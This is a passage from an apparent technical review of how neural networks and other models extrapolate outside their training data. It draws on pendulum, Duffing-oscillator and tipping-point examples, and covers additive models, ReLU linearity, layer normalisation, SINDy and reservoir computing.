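so the three known values determine the fourth. Without additivity, we could add any amount that appears only when both switches are on.

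*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves more generally that additive models extrapolate if the distribution of each variable barely changes, even when the combinations of variables change a great deal. The covariance of the features must also be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature nearly duplicates a combination of the others. Two-layer networks have no such guarantee.

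The hole in the middle of the pendulum recordings has marginal coverage but no joint coverage. An additive model can fill the hole if the recordings include swings of several sizes, because the angular acceleration is additive, even with friction proportional to speed. A single frictionless swing isn't enough. It traces a loop on which the energy is constant, and the energy is also a function of the angle plus a function of the velocity. Adding the energy, minus its value on the loop, to the model would therefore change the predictions in the hole without changing any on the loop. At 170°, additivity doesn't help because that angle never occurs in the data.

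Drugs taken together often interact, so additive models can fail for them. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow interactions but still train only on data in which one variable changes at a time. With a single interaction, their model is

y = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + g(β₁x₁ + … + β_d·x_d + noise).

The noise is inside g, an idea from *Engression* (2023). At a fixed dose of one drug, the noise moves the input of g up and down, so the spread of outcomes reveals g at input values that would otherwise require a second drug. The distributions of outcomes for single drugs provably determine the outcomes for all combinations within the tested dose ranges. The proof assumes noise with no upper or lower limit, outcomes that always rise with the noise, and a g that is built from exponentials and polynomials but is not itself a polynomial. When there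 are several interactions, the proof also restricts how the noise enters each one.

The method had mixed results on real drugs. In one screen of cancer drugs, Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and tested on 358,560 measurements of pairs. The method's mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary one. The training outcomes had a variance of 1, so the typical error was still about as large as their spread. In a larger screen, the additive network did best, with a mean squared error of 0.73 compared with 0.82 for the new method.

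*SEDGE* (2026) proves that the same data can determine what happens when two attributes occur together if we assume one structure for the process that generated the data, but leave it undetermined if we assume another.

### Very smooth targets

Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is holomorphic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, even for complex inputs. Two such functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so this assumption rules out rubber stops and bumps hidden in unobserved regions.

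Small errors can grow quickly outside the range of the data. If two polynomials of degree five agree to within a millionth at every angle from −10° to 10°, they differ by at most five millionths at 11°. At 170° they can differ by more than 22, a large error when approximating the sine, which never exceeds 1.

Adcock and colleagues prove how far stable extrapolation can go. Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1 in training and from −ω to ω in use. Their condition is

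(z^(2/p − 1) − 1)·B < ε, where z = ω + √(ω² − 1).

B is a sum of one number per variable, and each number is larger the less smooth the target is in that variable. With infinitely many variables, these numbers must also shrink fast enough. The allowance ε is fixed. With m exact examples, the error falls like m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, where the constant p is between 0 and 1. For p = ½, the error falls like 1/m, and the factor in front of B is 2.8 if the range grows by 10% and 51 if it doubles. Doubling the range is therefore possible only for targets whose B is about 18 times smaller than a 10% increase allows.

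When the condition holds, the error tends to zero even if every input after training lies outside the training range. The solutions of many differential equations depend on their parameters smoothly enough to meet the condition. However, the proof uses networks designed to imitate polynomials and assumes that training finds the best fit among them, so it doesn't cover an ordinary network trained by gradient descent.

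### Choosing and testing an assumption

The strongest assumption is that the formula is known, and a wrong formula can produce very large errors outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x − 1). The two functions differ by about 7.5% between 1 and 2, but at 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. They fitted formulas to noisy values of x² between 1 and 2. A fit that assumed a power law had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A fit that assumed exponential growth had an error above 9,999% there, although its error on the training range was only 3.2%.

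Some statisticians make an assumption about how the tails of distributions behave instead of choosing a formula for the whole function. *Progression* and *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory* (Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) both use extreme-value theory, which describes these tails. Carcaiso and colleagues have climate scenarios in mind, where future conditions may be more extreme than any on record. Like a formula for the whole function, the assumption about the tails has to hold beyond the last observation.

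In all these results, more data improve predictions in an unobserved region only through an assumption that connects it to the observed region. The most useful measurements are therefore those for which rival assumptions give different predictions. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the best test between two known candidates picks the right one with probability exactly Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)), where ε is the difference between their predictions at the points measured. At 30°, the sine law and the spring law differ by 0.024, about 50 times their difference in the original range of 5° to 10°. Four measurements at 30° therefore distinguish the two laws as well as 10,000 in the original range, though they wouldn't reveal a rubber stop at 90°.

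## Experiments on simple functions outside the training range

A network trained on recordings of a pendulum's small swings will still predict how it behaves at 170°, even though the recordings can't determine this. In experiments on simple functions, a ReLU network's predictions usually continue in a straight line from the edge of its data. The predictions of networks that take images or text often move towards a constant instead. Neither pattern depends on how the target function behaves outside the data, so the predictions are right only where the function happens to follow the same pattern.

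### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* tested ReLU networks on quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and sums of absolute values. Each network was trained on 20,000 noise-free examples with one, two or eight inputs. The training inputs were within 0.5 or 1 of zero, and the test inputs went as far as 2, 5 or 10. Outside the training range, the networks got the first three types of function wrong. With suitable training settings, they got the sums of absolute values right, because |x| is a straight line in each direction from zero.

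The researchers also measured how closely the predictions followed a straight line. They tested more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that ReLU networks with any number of layers become linear far enough from the origin in every direction, but their theorem gives no rate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves a rate for networks with one layer of neurons. At distance t from the origin, the slope along a ray differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that starts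 from random weights and learns in tiny steps. Under these conditions each weight barely moves, and training gives the same result as kernel regression, a simpler method.

The positions of the bends may explain why the rate is 1/t. Along a ray in direction v, a neuron with weights w and bias b bends at distance −b/(w·v). If the weights and biases start as standard normal random numbers, 25% of the neurons bend beyond distance 1, about 3% beyond distance 10 and 0.3% beyond distance 100. The slope changes only at bends, so fewer and fewer neurons remain to change it as the distance grows.

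The same paper's guarantee for linear targets requires many examples from a training distribution that covers a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. For a target with d inputs and no constant term, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d inputs at right angles to one another and their negatives. The researchers computed the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

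Ordinary linear regression needs only d examples to learn a linear function of d inputs. A ReLU network needs more because its slope can differ on the two sides of zero. If the target is 2x and every training input is positive, 2·ReLU(x) fits the training data perfectly but predicts zero for every negative input. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one input was always 0.1 or when some inputs were always positive. The same problem could arise when learning friction proportional to speed, which is a linear target, from recordings of a robot joint that only turns clockwise.

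Experiments on simple functions are good for isolating a mechanism because the data are plentiful and exact, which rules out noise and scarce data as causes of the errors. But the researchers chose the functions and how far outside the training range to test them, so the results don't show how often a deployed model receives inputs that far from its training data, or how sharply real target functions curve there.

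### A pendulum trained on small swings

Suppose a network learns the strength of gravity's pull on a pendulum from angles θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, or about 29° either side of hanging down. In units of the pull at 90°, the true value is sin θ. At the edge of the data its value is sin 0.5 = 0.479 and its slope is cos 0.5 = 0.878. If the network continues in a straight line from there, its prediction for larger angles is

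0.479 + 0.878·(θ − 0.5).

| Angle | True pull | Predicted pull |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| 170° | 0.17 | 2.64 |
| 180° | 0 | 2.80 |
| 190° | −0.17 | 2.95 |

The model's prediction of the pull on the pendulum is only 3% too high at 45°, well outside the training data. But an upright pendulum is balanced, and there the model predicts a pull back nearly three times as strong as gravity's maximum pull along the swing. Just past the top, gravity pulls a real pendulum down the far side, while the model still predicts a pull back. In a rollout of the model without friction, the pendulum would need about 1.5 times as much speed at the bottom as a real one to reach the top.

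Real networks follow this line only roughly, because small errors in the fit can change the slope at the edge of the training range. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, with five random starts for each. Outside the training range, the networks typically continued whatever trend they had near its edge.

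### Drift towards a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight data sets and compared their predictions with the best constant output, which is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the average target value in the training data for squared error, and the share of each category in the training data for classification.

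The team measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate, simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to the best constant. This trend held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers, but it failed in some cases, such as on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network.

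Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. After training, each layer responds mainly to a few directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. The team calculated what the last layers would output with no signal at all, and the result was close to the best constant prediction.

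A ReLU network's output can grow linearly on some inputs outside the training range and stay nearly constant on others, because the inputs change in different ways. Moving outwards along a ray makes an input larger without changing its direction, and a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. Rotating a photograph or adding noise to it mostly changes the direction, while the pixel values stay within a fixed range. In 1,000 dimensions, the component of a randomly directed input along any given weight vector is typically only about 3% of the input's length, so a neuron receives little signal unless the input is also very large. Ziomek and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their theory implies that, in very high dimensions, a wide ReLU network's output is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, and most inputs of that size may already be unlike the training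 data.

On this account, the predictions of a dynamics model that uses joint angles and speeds should continue in a straight line when a joint moves faster than it did in training. If the model uses camera images, its predictions may drift towards a constant in an unfamiliar room. Kang and colleagues did not test dynamics models, and they leave problems with several steps to future research.

A constant can also be a bad prediction. For the pendulum, the average training output is zero if the swings are symmetric. That prediction is correct when the pendulum is upright, but at 90° it is wrong by the full strength of the pull. In one experiment, the team chose a training task that would make the drift toward a constant useful. A network predicted the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct category out of ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant predictions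 are −3.5 for each category and 0 for declining, so the network declined more often as noisier images moved its predictions toward these values. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined.

### Attempts to change the pattern

Layer normalisation, a common step in neural networks, subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. If an input far from the origin becomes ten times larger, so do the values, and the division cancels the increase. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, within fixed limits for all inputs. They also trained finite networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation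 and 0.31 without it, although the two did almost equally well on small proteins. Layer normalisation suits targets that stay bounded, but it makes predictions worse where a trend continues outside the training range.

For periodic targets, Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function called Snake,

x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency. They prove that a wide enough Snake network can match any reasonably smooth periodic function over all inputs. Like the universal approximation theorems for bounded regions, this doesn't show that training finds the right weights. In their own test, Snake continued a sine wave at the right frequency with a slightly wrong height.

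Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that Snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether their frequency was fixed or trainable. Training often increased Snake's frequency parameter, *a*. Snake adds a wave of height 1/*a* to a straight line, so a large *a* makes the function almost straight, which helps fit the data but loses the periodicity. They also trained a single Snake neuron to learn the Snake function with *a* = 1, starting from values of *a* between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs reached 1, and the rest settled at other values nearby.

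The best method in their comparison trained many small networks, each with its own guess at the period, and kept improving the best guesses. Each network receives the remainder after dividing the input by its guess, so its output must repeat with that period. The method assumes that the signal is periodic, apart from a simple trend, and that someone can give a range for the period. The pendulum data above cover only 16% of a full turn, too little to reveal the period without an assumption about the shape of the curve.

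An engineer who knows that angles repeat can give the network cos θ and sin θ instead of the pendulum's angle θ, which makes the pull a linear function of the inputs. These inputs lie on a circle, and the small swings cover only a short arc of it. The theorem about linear targets requires training data in every direction from the circle's centre, so it still doesn't guarantee the right answer when the pendulum is at the top.

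*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* tested a network on three bodies moving under gravity. In training, the bodies were always at least 30 metres apart. In one test they were between 1 and 20 metres apart, where gravity is about 2 to 900 times as strong as at 30 metres. The network computed the effect of each pair of bodies and added the effects. It did poorly when it received only masses, positions and velocities. It did better when the researchers also supplied, for each pair, the other body's mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity can be calculated from the other inputs, but it is Newton's law of gravitation up to a constant, so the researchers had already done the nonlinear part of the calculation.

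Matching the activation function to the target can also help a network extrapolate, but not reliably. In the same paper, networks with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic targets correctly with two layers but not with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Dakhmouche and Gorji make a less specific assumption, that the true function satisfies a simple differential equation. They argue that a model extrapolates better if its building blocks satisfy equations of different kinds, a property they call structural variability. To increase it, they added together sigmoid networks with different numbers of layers. The table gives the mean squared error outside the training range.

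| Target | Standard network | Combined network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The error on tanh quadrupled but stayed small. On electricity data, the combined network's error was 23% lower over the shortest forecasting window but only 1% lower over the longest. The theory is weaker than the results on periodic functions suggest. Its detailed proof covers only models whose building blocks all satisfy one fixed linear equation, a condition that sigmoid networks with adjustable weights don't meet. A sum of sigmoid networks also levels off to a constant far from the data, so the improvement on the sine can't continue indefinitely beyond the training range.

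Symbolic models replace the network with an explicit formula. Dakhmouche and Gorji note that the Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence very badly. A network can also include symbolic operations, such as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition (a linear operation), and exponentials, which turn the sum back into a product. All these methods, like the equation libraries that researchers use for dynamical systems, assume that the true law is a fairly short combination of the available operations. When that assumption is wrong, a formula can do much worse than a straight line, as did the exponential that Aguilar and colleagues fitted to data from x².

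### Distance from the data when there are many inputs

It is easy to tell whether the pendulum's angle is inside its training range, but harder to tell for a photograph, which has thousands of inputs. New photographs almost always lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks which classify them well are extrapolating. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data which vary in many independent ways require extrapolation in this sense. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reached the same result for standard image classifiers, both for pixels and for the networks' internal features.

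Suppose 1,000 training points and one new point are drawn from the same distribution, each with 1,000 independent coordinates. The new point has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the training range in any given coordinate. It has an 86% chance of doing so in at least one coordinate, which puts it outside the convex hull of the training points. The total probability of being outside the hull is even higher, because a point can be outside it while staying within the training range in every coordinate.

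Balestriero and colleagues also generated points along a single bent line in spaces of various dimensions. One number was enough to locate each point, but the amount of data needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the line. They were anticipating the objection that photographs vary in only a few ways and so lie on a low-dimensional surface.

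Whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on how we describe the input. If we record a pendulum's angle as cos θ and sin θ, every recorded angle is a point on a circle, and no point on a circle is inside the convex hull of other points on it. Every new angle then counts as extrapolation, even one halfway between two recorded angles a hundredth of a degree apart. If we record the angle as a single number, a prediction at that halfway angle counts as interpolation.

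In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) studied networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the outputs of these neurons into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and found that four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In this compressed description, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

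Being inside the hull still didn't predict accuracy well. Closeness to training images predicted it better, and mattered most in the best networks. This is good evidence that distance in a learned representation is more informative than the hull, at least for in-distribution images like those studied. Distance may be less reliable for unfamiliar inputs, because the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues observed could give very different inputs similar representations.

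### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can learn a function from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. The prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input, and the model predicts its output. Either the function or the inputs in the prompt can differ from those in training.

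In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sets of linear functions that varied in diversity. When diversity was low, the models learned from prompts only if the function resembled those in training. Above a certain level of diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. The team saw similar switches in nonlinear problems.

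*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers learned to fit new linear functions from prompts but failed when the distribution of the prompts changed. Some researchers had proposed that such models carry out least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Least squares would have kept working after that change, so the models had probably learned something specific to their training data.

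*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that a transformer learned from English text to break simple substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another. It also broke ciphers on random strings of letters, with accuracy close to that of known attacks, but it needed more examples in the prompt to match its accuracy on English. This is a milder test than a pendulum at an angle it never reached in training, because random strings change how often each letter appears but keep the same alphabet and kind of rule.

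## Experiments that leave out part of a physical system's behaviour

A dynamics model that gets a force wrong may also get the system's final behaviour wrong in a rollout. To test this, researchers have trained models on recordings of only some of a system's behaviours and compared the models' rollouts with the behaviours left out. General-purpose models mostly failed to reproduce the missing behaviours. They did better when the recordings started from a wide range of states, or when researchers built correct knowledge of the system into the models.

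### A system with two resting places

Imagine a ball rolling along a track with two valleys and a hump between them. Friction slows the ball until it comes to rest at the bottom of one valley. The Duffing oscillator describes this kind of motion with two equations for the position x and the velocity y:

dx/dt = y,

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

The term −y/2 is friction. The rest of the second equation, x − x³/10, is the force from the slope of the track. It is zero at the top of the hump, where x = 0, and at the bottom of the valleys, where x is about ±3.16.

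An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. The Duffing oscillator has two attractors, each a single state with the ball at rest in a different valley. In other systems, an attractor can be a repeating cycle or a chaotic motion that never repeats. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system with more than one attractor is multistable. Some neurons, for example, can either stay quiet or fire repeatedly under the same conditions.

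Basins don't overlap, so a recording that ends in the left valley contains no state from the right valley's basin, however long it runs. But the left basin includes some states in which the ball is in the right valley, because a ball there that is moving left fast enough will cross the hump and may settle on the left.

### Models trained on one basin

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of general-purpose model on four Duffing trajectories from the same basin. The first was a recurrent network, which predicts the next state from the current one. The second was a neural ODE, which predicts rates of change that a standard numerical method then adds up over time. The third was a reservoir computer, which passes the data through a network with fixed random weights and trains only the final layer. The team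 trained each kind 50 times and ran the trained models from a grid of 100 starting states that covered both basins.

They scored the rollouts by a statistical error and a topological error instead of average error, because in a chaotic system even an excellent model's predictions soon diverge from the recording. The statistical error compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting states for which the model gets the type or location of the final behaviour wrong.

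All three kinds of model reproduced the training trajectories but failed on the other basin. Göring and colleagues prove that when a model lacks an attractor, its error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. The two Duffing basins are mirror images, so a model that sends every trajectory to the left valley is wrong for half the starting states on a symmetrical grid.

The straight-line predictions common in ReLU networks would have this effect. Near the bottom of the left valley, the force is about −2 times the distance from the bottom. A model that continued this line to the bottom of the right valley would predict a leftward force of 12.6 there. The true force there is zero, so the model would miss that resting point.

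The same architectures learned both basins when the training data included both, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027, so neither the hypothesis class nor the training algorithm made the failure inevitable. The team also varied the amount of data, training ten recurrent networks at each size. The error fell quickly as the data set grew if the data came from both basins, but levelled off at a high value if the data came from only one.

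These comparisons are good evidence that the missing basin caused the failure, because the system, architecture and amount of data were the same and only the source of the data differed. The team repeated the test on a three-variable chaotic system with two attractors. All three kinds of model failed again, and many of the neural ODEs' rollouts grew without limit.

### Infinitely many laws that fit one basin

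Göring and colleagues also prove that data from one basin cannot identify the right law if the hypothesis class contains every smooth law of motion. This is the identification problem again, and the proof uses another bump. Let f be the true law, and choose a small region of the unseen basin away from its attractor. Let Λ be a smooth function that equals 1 in the middle of this region and 0 outside it. Let s be a law under which nearby states settle at some point in the middle. The combined law

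g = (1 − Λ)·f + Λ·s

is identical to f throughout the seen basin, but it has a false resting place in the unseen one. Each choice of resting place gives a different law, so infinitely many laws fit the seen basin perfectly and are wrong in the unseen one. The theorem doesn't say which of these laws training will choose, or whether it will choose the true one instead.

### When one trajectory is enough

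SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) uses a much smaller hypothesis class. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, and the method looks for an equation that combines only a few of them. It estimates the rates of change from the recording, fits a coefficient to each term by regression and sets the small coefficients to zero. For the Duffing oscillator, a library of all products of x and y up to the third degree has ten terms: 1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y, xy² and y³. The oscillator's two equations therefore have 20 coefficients, and only four of the true values are nonzero.

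If the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory usually determines the law everywhere. Göring and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are trajectories along which some combination of library terms is always zero. Frictionless systems often have this problem because their energy is constant along each trajectory. This is also why a single frictionless swing wasn't enough for an additive model. A user can check for the problem with a short calculation on the data, and removing terms from the library can make the answer unique again.

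When its library contained the necessary terms, SINDy recovered both basins of the Duffing oscillator and of the chaotic system from data in one basin. Without the cubic term, its equation for the Duffing oscillator was at best accurate near the data. For instance, a quadratic formula can match the force and its first two derivatives at the bottom of the left valley, but it puts the top of the hump at x = −1.05 instead of 0. Beyond that point it predicts a rightward force that keeps growing, so the right valley disappears.

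An assumption less specific than a list of terms can also help a network generalise. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2024), in *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, modelled two interacting proteins whose equations stay the same if the proteins swap places. An ordinary network failed outside the training region, but a network built to respect this symmetry and to separate each protein's own dynamics from the interaction gave good predictions well beyond it.

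The Duffing oscillator has a symmetry too. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves its equations unchanged, so every recording from the left basin has a mirror image in the right one. An engineer who knew this could create training data for the unseen basin without measuring anything there. But if one valley were deeper than the other, the mirrored data would be wrong, and recordings from the left basin alone might not reveal the mistake.

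### Why training loses the second basin

Some weight settings let a recurrent network reproduce both Duffing basins, and these settings also fit data from one basin well. To find out why training on one basin doesn't lead to them, Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both basins and retrained each network 20 times on data from a single basin. The error on that basin hardly changed, but the error on the other rose about 20-fold. Similar forgetting occurred in the chaotic system and in a six-variable model of the atmosphere.

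The team examined five of the original networks to see how small changes to the weights affect the loss. In some directions the loss curves upward, so moving the weights either way makes the fit worse. In others it is flat or curves slightly downward. A point where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others is a saddle point, and training can move away from it.

| Curvature of the loss | Directions, data from both basins | Directions, data from one basin |
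|---|---|---|
| Upward | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Downward | 150 | 90 |

The networks were at saddle points with either data set. Removing one basin's data mainly increased the share of flat directions, from 36% to 62%, while the number of downward directions fell. The weights can drift along flat directions with almost no effect on the loss, and nothing in the remaining data preserves the second basin.

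The starting weights also favour a single attractor. The team ran untrained recurrent networks with random weights from many starting states. With the small weights that researchers normally use, every network had only one resting point. Larger weights produced more attractors, but those networks were almost impossible to train. Göring and colleagues consider the effect of the starting weights less important than what happens during training. The retraining experiment supports this view, because its networks started with both attractors and still lost one.

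Their last explanation concerns the width of minima, meaning how far the weights can move from a solution before the loss rises noticeably. Gradient descent tends to end in wide minima, which many researchers associate with good generalisation, although others dispute the link. Here the networks that generalised, which were trained on both basins, had narrower minima on average. Their weights could move less far before the loss on one shared trajectory rose by 5%. This fits the idea that training avoids the solutions that generalise, but it is only a correlation. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence because the team changed the data and observed the effect.

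### Recordings that start further from rest

Training on one basin sometimes works. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained reservoir computers on ten trajectories from one basin of the same Duffing oscillator. They drew the starting positions and velocities from a square centred on zero and varied the square's size. Before each prediction, the model received the first ten observations of the new trajectory.

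When the starting values ranged from −10 to 10, the models located the unseen attractor and predicted the right basin for almost all starting states except those near the boundary. With ranges of ±8 and ±6, they still found the attractor but made more mistakes for distant starting states. With a range of ±4, they missed it and predicted a false resting place near x = 1.11.

Once the range reached about ±7, models trained on one basin did as well as models trained on both. Training on a few trajectories from a wide range gave useful predictions, but training on many from a narrow range did not. These results agree with Göring and colleagues' finding that more data from one basin need not help, but show that the choice of data within the basin matters a great deal.

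A likely reason is that a ball with plenty of energy crosses the hump several times before it settles, so recordings that end on the left include fast passes through the right valley. These recordings contain no state from the right basin, but they show the force at positions in the right valley. The acceleration is a function of position plus a function of velocity, so an additive model could combine these passes with slower motion recorded elsewhere. A reservoir computer isn't restricted to additive functions and must rely on its inductive bias to combine them in a similar way. Norton and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from the training method, which keeps the weights in the final layer small, but they leave a mathematical explanation to future work.

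The two experiments also differed in other ways. Göring and colleagues recorded each trajectory for 40 time units. Friction shrinks a small swing about 150-fold in 20 time units, so much of their data shows a ball almost at rest. Norton and colleagues kept only the first five time units. They also penalised large weights and supplied ten observations before each prediction, whereas Göring and colleagues gave their reservoir computers one. Some of these differences may have contributed to the better results, but changing only the range of starting states was enough to change the outcome.

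The method was less accurate on a harder system, a pendulum swinging above three magnets. The pendulum comes to rest over one of them, and the boundaries between the starting states that lead to each magnet are so intricate that a tiny error can change the outcome. Zhang and Cornelius had trained reservoir computers on a single trajectory of this system and tested whether they could reproduce it (*Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, 2022). The models needed real observations until the pendulum had almost too little energy to escape its final magnet, by which time there was little left to predict.

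Norton and colleagues used a much larger reservoir and 100 trajectories, all ending at the same magnet. Their model predicted the right magnet for 67% of starting states, compared with 47% for guessing whichever magnet was nearest when the prediction began. It reproduced the overall pattern of the basins and almost never produced a false attractor. However, it predicted that the pendulum would circle one of the unseen resting places instead of stopping there.

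### Predicting past a tipping point

A system's behaviour can also change when a control parameter changes. A control parameter is a quantity, such as the strength of heating, that stays fixed during a recording but can differ between recordings. At a tipping point, a small change in a control parameter alters the type of long-run behaviour, for example from rest to oscillation. In these experiments, the training data include no recordings made beyond the tipping point.

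Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, worked with models that learn a whole family of systems at once. Training gives each system its own number l, called a feature, and every weight θ in that system's network has the form

θ = θ_c + l·θ_v,

where all the systems share θ_c and θ_v. After training, l usually follows the control parameter p closely. To make predictions for a new value of p, the researchers fit a curve to l against p, extend it to the new value and use the resulting weights. This takes no recordings from the new conditions, though in these tests the researchers did need to know the value of p. Earlier models of this type usually needed retraining to work beyond a tipping point, and Trede and colleagues identify three ways in which their structure differs from that of typical physical systems.

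One mismatch is that the feature l affects too much. Whether a small disturbance grows or dies out depends on the Jacobian, a table of how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. In Lorenz-63, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere, the heating parameter ρ appears in one of the table's nine entries, but in the learned model l can change all nine. The unwanted changes may be harmless within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance beyond it and can create false tipping points. The remedy is to push most of the numbers in θ_v towards zero with a sparsity penalty and to limit how many independent patterns of change they can contain.

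Another mismatch arises when a single feature controls both where a system rests and how fast it returns there. Consider a one-variable model dx/dt = w·x + h, where w = w_c + l·w_v, h = h_c + l·h_v, and l is the feature. Its resting point is −h/w. As l grows, w keeps growing, but the resting point approaches the fixed value −h_v/w_v. In Lorenz-63, the Jacobian grows in proportion to ρ and the resting points keep moving away from the origin, so this kind of model eventually gets one of the two wrong. Feature splitting solves this by using one feature for the weights that affect the Jacobian and another for the constants that only shift the resting points.

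The remaining mismatch affects models that predict the next state directly. Even if the rates of change depend linearly on p, the change over a whole time step also involves p² and higher powers, much as two years of compound interest involves the square of the interest rate. Weights that depend linearly on l can't generally reproduce this when there are several variables. Neither remedy fixes it, so Trede and colleagues derive a limit on how far to trust the model:

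size of ½(J − I)² ≤ ε.

Here J is the model's Jacobian for one time step, I is the Jacobian of a system in which nothing changes, and ε is the error the user will tolerate. For one variable and ε = 0.005, the model is within the limit if a small disturbance grows or shrinks by at most 10% per step. The formula estimates only the largest part of this error, so staying within the limit doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Neural ODEs avoid the mismatch because they learn the rates of change.

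The team tested the remedies on Lorenz-63 and on the Selkov model, which describes how a cell's breakdown of sugar can oscillate. They trained ten models for each version of the method.

| System | Training data | Conditions beyond the training data | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | ρ from 5 to 22.5, always settles at a resting point | ρ up to 35, with chaos from about 24 | Sparsity and rank limits, and most of all these combined with splitting |
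| Selkov | b from 0.8 to 1.1, always settles at a resting point | b down to 0.3, with oscillation and then rest again | Feature splitting |

For Lorenz-63 at ρ = 29, a recurrent model with the sparsity and rank limits reproduced the chaotic motion, while one without them settled at a resting point. Feature splitting alone was not enough. In the Selkov model, splitting gave much lower errors outside the training range, and the models predicted both the start of the oscillation and the return to rest. Adding a second feature without splitting the weights didn't have the same effect, and the sparsity and rank limits brought no consistent further gain. Trede and colleagues present most of the gains as curves of the distance between the true and predicted long-run behaviour, and they don't give an overall percentage improvement.

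Some of these predictions required less extrapolation than the ranges suggest. In the Selkov equations, oscillation begins when b falls to 0.79, just outside the training range, and stops at 0.42, so predicting the return to rest is more impressive than predicting the onset of oscillation. In Lorenz-63, trajectories near the top of the training range can move chaotically for some time before they settle, so the training data probably contained some chaotic motion. The tests also provide little evidence about the time-step mismatch, because the leading p² term is zero in both systems.

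### Systems with unknown equations

In all these experiments, the researchers generated the data from known equations, so they could count the attractors, choose which one to withhold and check the predictions. Most research on learning dynamics from data does not include even this test. Of the 59 papers that Göring and colleagues surveyed, only three used multistable systems and six used experimental data.

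Methods that succeed because of built-in knowledge may do much worse when that knowledge is slightly wrong. Zhang and Cornelius tested a version of reservoir computing that, like SINDy, uses terms chosen by the user. Given the exact formula for the magnets' pull, it could reconstruct the pendulum's intricate basins from a single trajectory. A 1% uncertainty in that formula made its predictions barely better than random guesses. Such errors matter less when the basins are simpler, but nobody has a complete list of the right terms for a brain or the climate. A very large library of terms doesn't solve this, since many different laws built from it may fit the same data.

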